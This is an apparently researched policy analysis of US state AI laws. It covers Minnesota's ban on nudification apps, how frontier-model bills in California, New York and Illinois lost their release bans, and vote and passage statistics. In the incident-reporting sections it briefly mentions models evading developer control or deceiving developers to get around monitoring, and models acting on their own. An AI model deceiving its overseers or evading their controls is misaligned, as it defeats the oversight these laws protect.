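In 2026 Minnesota went beyond its earlier laws and banned companies from offering the "nudify" function itself. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video of an identifiable person to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part is that individual's. Anyone who owns or controls a website, application, program or other service must not let users access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one for them. The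 law also bans advertising such a service.

The act's operative clause binds only those who own, control or advertise the service, so the act does not punish users. The overview in *Act Summary Chapter 72* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) describes the act more broadly, as prohibiting the "access, download, or use" of the technology. People who spread the images remain subject to the 2023 law.

The act exempts tools that require the user's own "technical skill", meaning that the user must apply substantial individual skill and judgment to control the output. This appears to protect ordinary image editors, which a skilled person could use to make the same picture by hand. An app that needs only a photo and a click is not exempt. Ding and colleagues conclude that the act mainly covers the apps and websites through which people use AI, not the underlying models. The word "software" leaves some room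 to argue that the act also covers a model people can download, but the exemption would apply if getting such images out of the model took real skill.

The act has none of the election laws' limits. It applies all year and has no exception for labeled images. It does not require proof that the company knew of the use or intended any harm. A violation can occur even if nobody shares the image, and the text has no exception for a person who consents. The person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

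Of the narrow laws, this one comes closest to banning a capability. It still requires less than a conditional release ban in one respect, because a company can keep a general-purpose image generator on the market if it blocks the forbidden use.

The Minnesota act is stricter in another respect, because it has no reasonableness test. It also doesn't make clear whether a company "allows" a use when a user gets around its filters. Elon Musk's company xAI, which is challenging the act on free speech grounds, says its Grok Imagine tool has "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Legislators could write such an absolute rule partly because a court has a finished picture to examine, as with election deepfakes.

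The votes were nearly unanimous, but a similar proposal did not pass in the previous session, when lawmakers folded it into a larger package (FOX 9, *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill*). H.F. 1606 dates from February 2025 and, as introduced, defined only intimate parts and nudification (Pampuch, 2026, *Bill Summary H.F. 1606 As Introduced*). The advertising ban and the definition of technical skill appear in the March version (Pampuch, 2026, *Bill Summary H.F. 1606 First Engrossment*). The ACLU of Minnesota supported the bill, though it might have been expected to raise free speech objections (ACLU of Minnesota, 2026, *HF 1606*).

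The Minnesota House passed HF 1606, the bill on nudification technology, by 132 votes to 1 (MinneapoliMedia, *Minnesota House Passes Bill Targeting AI “Nudification” Technology; Senate Action Pending*, 2026). The Senate passed it on 29 April by 65 to 0 (Digital Policy Alert, *Minnesota Senate adopted Bill prohibiting access to nudification technology (HF 1606)*, 2026). The act took effect on 1 August, but a federal appeals court put it on hold on 2 October while xAI's case continues.

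The order of events supports the explanation based on visible victims. In late December 2025, between the bill's introduction and its passage, users of xAI's Grok chatbot generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls, more than 6,700 an hour according to Ding and colleagues. The bill was already ten months old, so the episode cannot have prompted it, but it gave legislators a reason to pass it. MPR News reported that Minnesota has since defended the act by citing the amount of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine generate. The votes are harder to reconcile with the idea that resistance to a bill depends on how much it burdens organised firms, because the act exposes a large AI company to very heavy penalties and only one legislator voted against it.

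## How the wording of the frontier bills changed from draft to law

No frontier bill contained a prohibition as absolute as Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. A comparison of five official texts shows where the conditional bans on release were removed and what replaced them.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed. A year later he signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The RAISE Act has two versions, the text the legislature passed in June 2025 and its replacement in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 came last. The table lists the five texts in chronological order.

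| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | SB 315 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a fine-tuned version costing over $10 million | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a distilled version costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
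| Developers with the main duties | Anyone who trains a covered model | Those who have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparable harm | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
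| Conditional release ban | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | No | No | No | No |
| Safety framework | Before training | Before release | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, with more detail | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
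| Whistleblower protection | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers who work on the risk | No | Employees who work on the risk | No | Employees who work on the risk |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if there was harm or imminent danger | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
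| Court order against a release | Yes | Yes | Not provided for | Not provided for | Not provided for |

### Where the release bans disappear

SB 1047's ban, in section 22603(c), applies "if there is an unreasonable risk" that a model will "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban also covers derivatives, including unmodified copies and some copies that other people have fine-tuned (trained further on additional data).

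SB 53 is a new bill, not an edited SB 1047, and has no clause corresponding to the earlier bill's section 22603(c). The closest text is a statement of intent in the legislature's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the findings impose no duty. The amended RAISE Act repeats the statement almost word for word.

The deletion is easier to trace in New York. In the text the New York State Senate published in 2025, section 1421(2) provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" at unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rule appeared under the heading "Transparency requirements", though it restricted deployment. The 2026 act repeals the whole article and inserts a new one with the same number and short title, in which section 1421(2) requires a developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. The repeal also removed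 a separate duty, in section 1421(1)(e), to put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk.

The only bar on deployment left in the new article is the filing requirement in section 1428 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

New York's ban may have been in force for eight days. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The ninetieth day was 19 March, so the ban applied from then until the amendment was signed, if both texts are read literally. The amendment moved the original act's starting date to 1 January 2027 and set the repeal for the same day, which keeps the ban from taking effect again.

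Some changes made a bill stricter. An early draft of SB 1047 included a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most duties if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing that exemption and adding independent audits from 2028. The final text moved the start of the audits up to 2026.

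### From training costs to revenue

The enacted laws assign the heaviest duties to companies based on their revenue instead of their spending on computation. They count revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied in full to a start-up that spent $1 billion training a model and earned $300 million last year. Under the three enacted laws, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to write a safety framework. It must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the civil penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large developers, so the start-up would owe no penalty under these laws for skipping the model report.

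The newer test is broader in one respect, because it has no minimum cost. As computation gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations may cost well under $100 million, and the model will still count. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and might then require further legislation.

The original RAISE Act also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its output, to give the smaller model similar abilities. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its computation cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The amended act, SB 53 and SB 315 have no such rule, but they do count computation from later fine-tuning and other modifications toward a model's total.

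SB 1047 was also the only one of the five to regulate companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. It would have required them to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using.

In SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly gave "artificial intelligence" the meaning it has in the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, a narrow law on digital copies of people's voices and appearance. The precedent view predicts this kind of reuse, but this example is weak evidence because the bill's duties depend on its definition of a frontier model, which closely follows California's.

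### What counts as severe harm

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conduct by a model, with limited human supervision, that would be a crime if a person did it. It also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which would have left courts some room to decide what else counted.

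The original RAISE Act used numerical thresholds and had no catch-all. The enacted laws lowered the threshold from 100 victims to more than 50, but they require the harm to arise from a single incident. They also added a category for a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 1047, an attack on a power grid could count as a covered harm if a model gave a human hacker precise instructions. Under the enacted laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A company can therefore leave attacks by human hackers who use its model out of its safety framework, even if those attacks could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

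None of the five texts counts dangerous information just because a model produced it. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model would probably argue that the model's answers added little to what was already publicly available.

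### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before starting to train a model, to be able to shut it down. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model itself and all copies under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so it would have done little about an open-weight model after release.

SB 1047 required the developer to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, and to follow the protocol as written. The developer also had to consider that shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure. In a comparison of state and international rules, CSIS identified the shutdown duty as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and found it in none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

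### What California can still enforce

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. But the attorney general can sue for a penalty if a large developer does not follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document, does not report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. A false statement is excusable only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

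The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company takes when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those measures before release. But the law doesn't specify where any threshold must lie or which measures are good enough.

SB 1047 required a developer's protocol to contain protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. This may matter as much as the loss of the release ban, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" than a promise not to release a model until a named test shows a particular result.

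New York narrowed this gap a little. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the amended RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists both among the protections that go beyond California's.

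In an American Enterprise Institute report comparing the three enacted laws, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Companies that already published frameworks voluntarily can now be sued for breaking them. The requirement does much less to constrain companies whose commitments were weak.

### Incidents that no longer need reporting

California allows 15 days to report an incident, while the other texts allow 72 hours. The definition of an incident changed more than the deadline did.

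SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required reports of certain events that increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the failure of an important safeguard, and a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested.

Under the three enacted laws, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help make a weapon, SB 1047 would have given the company 72 hours after discovering the theft to tell the attorney general. Under the enacted laws, the company does not have to report the theft until someone is injured or a catastrophic risk leads to harm.

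The enacted laws make one exception to the injury requirement. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Most of the public will never see the individual incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, although the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes incidents under the law as going to the authorities and then to the public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an annual summary without company names. New York and Illinois also keep the reports out of public records, and their agencies will produce similar summaries from 2028 and 2029.

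### Which employees can speak up

If a company doesn't have to report a danger, the state may depend on an employee to report it. SB 1047 protected employees who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Its definition of employee included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

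SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and comes across a worrying test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also stop the retaliation while the case is pending.

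Illinois copied the ban on retaliation and the requirement for an anonymous reporting channel inside large developers, but left out those court remedies. Neither version of the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers.

### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois requires outside audits, the one substantial duty that California and New York lack. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Legislators had already proposed a yearly audit in SB 1047. CSIS found that an audit clause was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but did not appear in the final text. An early version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but the text that passed in June 2025 did not.

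The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the duty to publish and follow a framework begins a year later. A large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

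The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. Because section 10 requires the company to comply with its own framework, the auditor must look at what the company did as well as what it wrote. The company must provide unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

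The audit report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

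Illinois's audit uses a different standard from the one in SB 1047. SB 1047's auditor was to check compliance with the section that contained the release ban and the duty of reasonable care, so the auditor would have had to consider whether the company had kept its models from posing unreasonable risks. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a company could be found fully compliant even if its framework permits very dangerous releases. The Illinois audit also does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the act.

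### Penalties

Secondary accounts often get the penalties wrong. For example, SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, with no higher figure for repeat offenders, but the United States Studies Centre gives the maximum as $10 million for repeated violations.

SB 1047 tied its maximum penalty to the cost of the computation used to train the model. For a model that cost $100 million, the minimum for a newly trained model to qualify, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The original RAISE Act adopted those figures as fixed amounts. The amended RAISE Act cut them to $1 million and $3 million, and Illinois adopted the lower figures. For a company that only just qualifies as large, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue.

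SB 1047 was more lenient than the later laws in one way. A developer would have faced the percentage penalty only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The later laws allow a penalty for a missing document or a broken commitment even if no harm follows.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. For a company about to release a dangerous model, that threat would probably have mattered more than a fine. The enacted laws provide only for monetary penalties against developers that break their own frameworks. SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation.

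### A company whose tests find serious danger

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion has spent $300 million on computation to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. In the developer's own tests, the model gives a person without specialist training serious help toward an attack that could kill thousands. Engineers add safeguards, but testers still get around them fairly often. The company wants to release the model anyway. Assume also that every duty in the five texts is in force.

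Under SB 1047, the company must record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The company may not release the model if the remaining risk is unreasonable. To decide whether the company had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how its precautions compared with those of developers of similar models. The attorney general could seek an injunction before anyone was hurt, and a penalty of up to $30 million if the release caused harm or an imminent threat.

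The attorney general would have difficulty finding out in time, because the company has up to 30 days after the model's first public release, or its first internal use beyond testing, to submit its signed statement on the model's dangers. Until then, they would probably depend on a whistleblower.

Under the RAISE Act as passed, the company must add appropriate safeguards, and here too it may not release the model if the risk is still unreasonable. The attorney general could seek an injunction and up to $10 million without waiting for harm. But the company would have a defence that SB 1047 did not spell out. When a human carries out the attack, the harm counts against the company only if its conduct was a substantial factor, the attack was foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The company would argue that an attack was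 possible but not probable. Its own test results would make that argument harder but would not rule it out.

Under SB 53, whether a company can release a model depends on what it promised in its framework. If it promised not to release the model until its safeguards withstand testing, releasing it before then breaks the law and can cost the company up to $1 million, or 0.05% of its revenue. If it promised only that senior managers would weigh the risks and benefits, they can do that in a meeting and approve the release.

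The company could also weaken a strict framework before releasing the model. It would have to follow any procedure the framework contains for changes, but it has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. The law doesn't require it to publish these before the release, so the public might learn of the lower standard afterwards.

The developer must still publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the time of release. It may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Claiming that the tests found nothing serious would be a separate violation. The test result is not a reportable incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer.

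Under the amended RAISE Act, the outcome is nearly the same as in California. The act's requirement for detail would make a vague framework easier to challenge, and a repeat violation could cost $3 million. The company also needs a current disclosure statement on file, but the state cannot reject the statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The act does not protect employees who warn the state.

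Under SB 315, the company again has to follow its framework and summarise the results. Its auditor would later check whether the release complied and would have to report any material deviation. If the framework allowed the release, the auditor would have no deviation to report. If the company released the model in March and the auditor finished in November, the model would have been in use for eight months. The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

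The answers also differ if the company doesn't release the model publicly but lets its own engineers use it for ordinary work. The bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both cover such use, and the RAISE Act defines "deploy" to include the developer's own use of a model. The three enacted laws permit it but require the company to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require their agencies to agree to it.

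## How many bills passed, by what votes, and what surveys show

Far more states have election deepfake laws than frontier laws, which suggests that the narrower laws are easier to pass, but other measures are less clear. Most election deepfake bills fail, while all four frontier bills compared here passed both chambers, some almost unanimously. Illinois passed its frontier law before it had any election deepfake law.

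### From five states to 31

Five states had election deepfake laws before 2024, and Montana became the 25th in May 2025, according to *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, an announcement by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Most of the growth came in 2024, a presidential election year, when 16 states acted, according to *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. R Street's analysts saw little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared, yet lawmakers in 25 states were considering new proposals in 2025. This doesn't fit well with the view that laws follow visible victims.

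Growth then slowed. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 28 states with such laws in July 2025, and Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* names Maryland as the 30th in May 2026. Louisiana followed in June, and MultiState counted 31 states in July. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 31 if Massachusetts and Hawaii are excluded. Massachusetts's 2024 law expired the following February, and a court struck down Hawaii's.

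The figure of 31 does not always refer to the same states. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) cites an August count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found 29 states with laws in effect and two more, California and Hawaii, whose laws courts had permanently blocked. That total is also 31, but it includes Hawaii. Even without the two laws that courts blocked or struck down, California belongs on a list of states with election deepfake laws, because Public Citizen lists four others it has enacted, the latest in September 2026.

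Only three states have frontier AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes all three laws as built on the same template. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers in all three states, whereas states as different as California and Texas have election deepfake laws. The narrow laws have therefore spread more widely across the country.

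Public Citizen lists at least one attempt in each of the 17 states that have never enacted an election deepfake law, including Illinois. An Illinois senator introduced a bill in February 2023, and it failed the next year along with two House bills. In May 2026 lawmakers merged four later bills into a general elections bill, which had not become law by late October. SB 315, the state's frontier AI bill, also passed both chambers in May. A state can evidently regulate frontier developers without first regulating fake campaign videos, but Illinois had other narrow AI laws by then, so its history does not rule out the precedent view.

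### What share of the bills became law

Ballotpedia counted 174 state laws on deepfakes of every kind from 2019 to 10 July 2025. States where Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers enacted 80 of them, states under full Democratic control enacted 69, and states with divided government enacted 25. At least 83 of the laws had sponsors from both parties.

Most of the 174 laws are about fake sexual images and few are about elections, so the total doesn't show that election deepfake bills pass easily. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in 2025 up to that date, 42 dealt with sexually explicit material and only eight with political communications.

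Ballotpedia's figures also allow a rough success rate. Legislators introduced 335 deepfake bills in 2025 or carried them over from the year before, and 64, or 19%, had become law by 10 July. The rate differed greatly by sponsorship:

| Sponsors | Bills in 2025 sessions | Laws by 10 July 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties | 106 | 30 | 28% |
| Republicans only | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| Democrats only | 141 | 15 | 11% |

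Five of the 64 laws fall into none of these groups. Some legislatures were still in session in July, so the final rates were probably higher. The advantage of bipartisan bills may also reflect their content, since a sponsor can more easily recruit colleagues from the other party for a bill with little opposition.

The success rate of deepfake bills depends heavily on whose bill count is used, because trackers disagree about what counts as a deepfake bill. CAID found 125 for 2025, little more than a third of Ballotpedia's number. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analysed 319 bills for the whole period from 2019 to 2024. Dividing Ballotpedia's 64 laws by CAID's 125 bills would give a meaningless success rate of 51%.

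Public Citizen lists about 190 bills and other measures on election deepfakes since 2019, and 43 of them, a little over a fifth, became law. Some are still pending, and lawmakers merged others into bills that passed. New York has enacted two measures, one as part of the state budget, while 13 others failed. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state bills on AI of any kind between 2019 and 2024, of which 142, or about 16%, succeeded. An election deepfake bill therefore seems somewhat more likely to pass than the average AI bill, though it still usually fails.

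The four frontier bills are in this comparison because they reached a governor, so they can't be used to calculate a comparable passage rate. A fair rate would also count every frontier bill that died in committee.

### Vetoes

Governors can be compared more directly. The table below divides vetoed bills by all those that either became law or met a veto.

| Group of bills | Became law | Vetoed | Veto rate |
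|---|---|---|---|
| All deepfake bills, 2019 to 10 July 2025 (Ballotpedia) | 174 | 7 | 3.9% |
| Election deepfake bills, 2019 to 21 October 2026 (Public Citizen) | 43 | 4 | 8.5% |
| SB 1047, the RAISE Act, SB 53 and SB 315 | 3 | 1 | 25% |

Four frontier bills are too few to establish from veto rates alone that governors treat them more harshly than deepfake bills. One of the four was vetoed, compared with one in 26 deepfake bills. If governors vetoed frontier bills at the same 3.9% rate, independently of one another, the chance of at least one veto among the four would be about 15%. At the rate for election deepfake bills, it would be about 30%. Better evidence of harsher treatment is that Newsom signed many narrower AI bills in the year he vetoed SB 1047, 18 of them according to the think tank Brookings.

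Some of the narrow bills were also vetoed, as SB 1047 was. Louisiana's governor vetoed two election deepfake bills in June 2024, and Virginia's vetoed two in March 2025. If Ballotpedia's seven vetoes include those four, most of the vetoes were of election bills, even though election laws are a small share of the deepfake laws. Louisiana enacted a different bill two years later, much as California did after the SB 1047 veto. Public Citizen lists another Virginia bill that passed votes in both chambers in 2026 and then failed without a veto.

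A veto rate also doesn't reflect the changes a governor can win by threatening a veto. The RAISE Act counts as a success in the table, although Hochul signed it on terms that removed its conditional ban on releasing models.

### The floor votes

Legislative records show that bills in both groups passed by wide margins. The table's only deepfake law is Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which burdens large companies more directly than the usual law on election deepfakes does.

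| Bill | Floor votes, in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 1606, 2026 | House 132–1, Senate 65–0 | Signed, then put on hold by a court |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Senate 32–1, Assembly 48–16, Senate again 30–9 | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Senate 58–1, then passage in the Assembly the same day | Signed, then replaced |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Senate 37–0, Assembly 59–7, Senate again 29–8 | Signed |
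| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed |

The timing of the votes and the text each chamber voted on weaken the impression these figures give that a frontier bill is nearly as easy to pass as a ban on software that makes people in photographs appear nude.

The California Senate's 37–0 vote on SB 53 was on a smaller bill than the one that became law, so it does not show the Senate's view of the final text. LegiScan's *CA SB53*, a log of the bill's progress, dates the vote to 28 May 2025. Wiener expanded the bill into a transparency measure that July, and the Assembly amended it four times before passing it in September. Eight senators opposed the final text when it returned to the Senate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the 37–0 vote above a discussion of the September version, which the Senate had not yet voted on.

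SB 1047 lost support in the same way. According to California Legislature records, the Senate first passed it by 32 to 1 in May 2024, the Assembly then amended it five times, and the Senate approved the amended version in August by 30 to 9. In the Assembly, 15 members did not vote. A bill needs 41 votes there, a majority of the 80 seats, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Together with the 16 members who voted no, 39% of the Assembly withheld support. For SB 53, 7 members voted no and 14 did not vote, or 26% in total. Some nonvoters may have been absent, but the gap suggests that SB 53 was easier for the Assembly to accept.

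Early vote counts also cause confusion. Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 41 to 9, and a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 gave 45 to 7 instead of 59 to 7. The counts probably differ because members can add their votes after the first announcement if this doesn't change the result.

New York's bill passed 58–1 despite what City & State (2025) called "intense, last-minute lobbying" by technology companies. The bill's sponsor described "ferocious opposition" in his announcement on the New York State Senate website. PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, a bill-tracking page, shows that the bill left committee and passed both the Senate and the Assembly on 12 June 2025. The legislature did not deliver it to Governor Hochul until 9 December, which gave opponents about six more months to persuade her.

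The votes in Illinois came closest to real agreement. The Senate adopted four floor amendments to SB 315 and passed it on the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the House approved it six days later with no votes against. Republicans and Democrats in both chambers co-sponsored it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had supported the bill throughout, as Capitol News Illinois reported. The result fits the organised-opposition explanation, which predicts broad support for a bill that its main targets do not fight. Because the bill contained no conditional release ban, the vote does not show how one would have fared.

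Most bills also never get a floor vote. About 96% of bills in New York die in committee without being put on an agenda for a vote, according to a newsletter from the New York State Assembly (2026). In the session when the legislature passed the RAISE Act, the Senate also passed the New York AI Act, a broader bill on transparency and discrimination, but it died in the Assembly, as City & State noted. Public Citizen points out that election deepfake legislation has had bipartisan support in every state where it passed, but this doesn't show how much support it had in states where it didn't pass.

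### Studies of AI bills as a whole

Two research groups have tried to measure systematically which state AI bills pass. Neither studied frontier bills as a category, but their results help in judging the votes above.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) starts with 181 state bills on AI from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. The researchers collected over 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls, most of them on final passage. Two coders sorted the bills into those that protect consumers, for example from discrimination by an algorithm, and all others, many of which promote the AI industry. The researchers estimated how a legislator's party, ideology and other characteristics affected the chance of a "yes" vote.

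Parinandi and colleagues found that Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for consumer protection bills, but found no consistent difference between the parties on the other bills. They also found that votes on AI were at first less partisan than votes on other subjects, but had become more partisan than the average by 2022.

A Democrat had an estimated 99.8% chance of supporting a consumer protection bill and a Republican had an 84% chance, which is the 16-point gap. Nearly everyone voted yes even on these bills, which divided the parties most, because leaders seldom bring a bill to a final vote when they expect it to lose. By that standard, the California Assembly's vote on SB 1047, with 75% of the votes cast in favour, was unusually contested, while the New York Senate's 58–1 vote on the RAISE Act was ordinary.

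Parinandi and colleagues found that state legislatures were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high. They suggest that lawmakers worry about appearing to welcome a technology that might destroy jobs. They found weaker evidence that states under full Democratic control adopted more. The data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT or any of the frontier bills, and 32 roll calls are a small sample for generalising about 50 states. The study also cannot show what happened to bills that never came to a vote.

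In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) grouped 386 bills from the 2025 sessions into three themes and recorded how many had passed by 20 October 2025. Bills on responsible governance, which the researchers describe as standard institution-building, passed most often, with 44 of 114 enacted. Of the bills on transparency and trust, 15.5% had passed and 80% were still pending. Bills to protect individuals passed least often.

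Denford and colleagues then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of state characteristics that tended to occur with bills passing or failing, rather than estimating each factor's separate effect. They used six conditions, including income, workforce skills, the business environment and the governor's party. One combination associated with bills not passing was high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate. They speculate that such states often host technology companies powerful enough to slow a bill that voters might like.

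This fits the explanation based on organised opposition but only weakly supports it, because the analysis did not measure lobbying and the researchers present the mechanism as a guess. California and New York are both rich Democratic states. SB 53 became law in California three weeks before the 20 October cutoff. New York's RAISE Act had passed both chambers by then but had not been signed, so it would have looked like an unfinished bill even though most of the legislative work was over.

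### Why Brookings and Ballotpedia disagree about intimate images

Denford and colleagues, repeating a finding from the first article in their series, report that bills against nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material were the most numerous kind in 2025, and that none had become law at the time of that analysis. Ballotpedia, however, counted 42 new laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in the same year. The first finding would place fake intimate images among the hardest subjects to legislate on, while Ballotpedia's count would place them among the easiest.

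The different cutoff dates explain only a little of this gap. The first article, published by Brookings, used data up to 27 June 2025, when 22 of 260 measures had passed, while Ballotpedia's data ended on 10 July. States could hardly have enacted all 42 laws in the 13 days between. Brookings also looked only at bills from the 2025 session, so it left out the laws that 32 states already had at the start of the year. That would affect a count of states, but it cannot explain why 42 laws from 2025 are missing.

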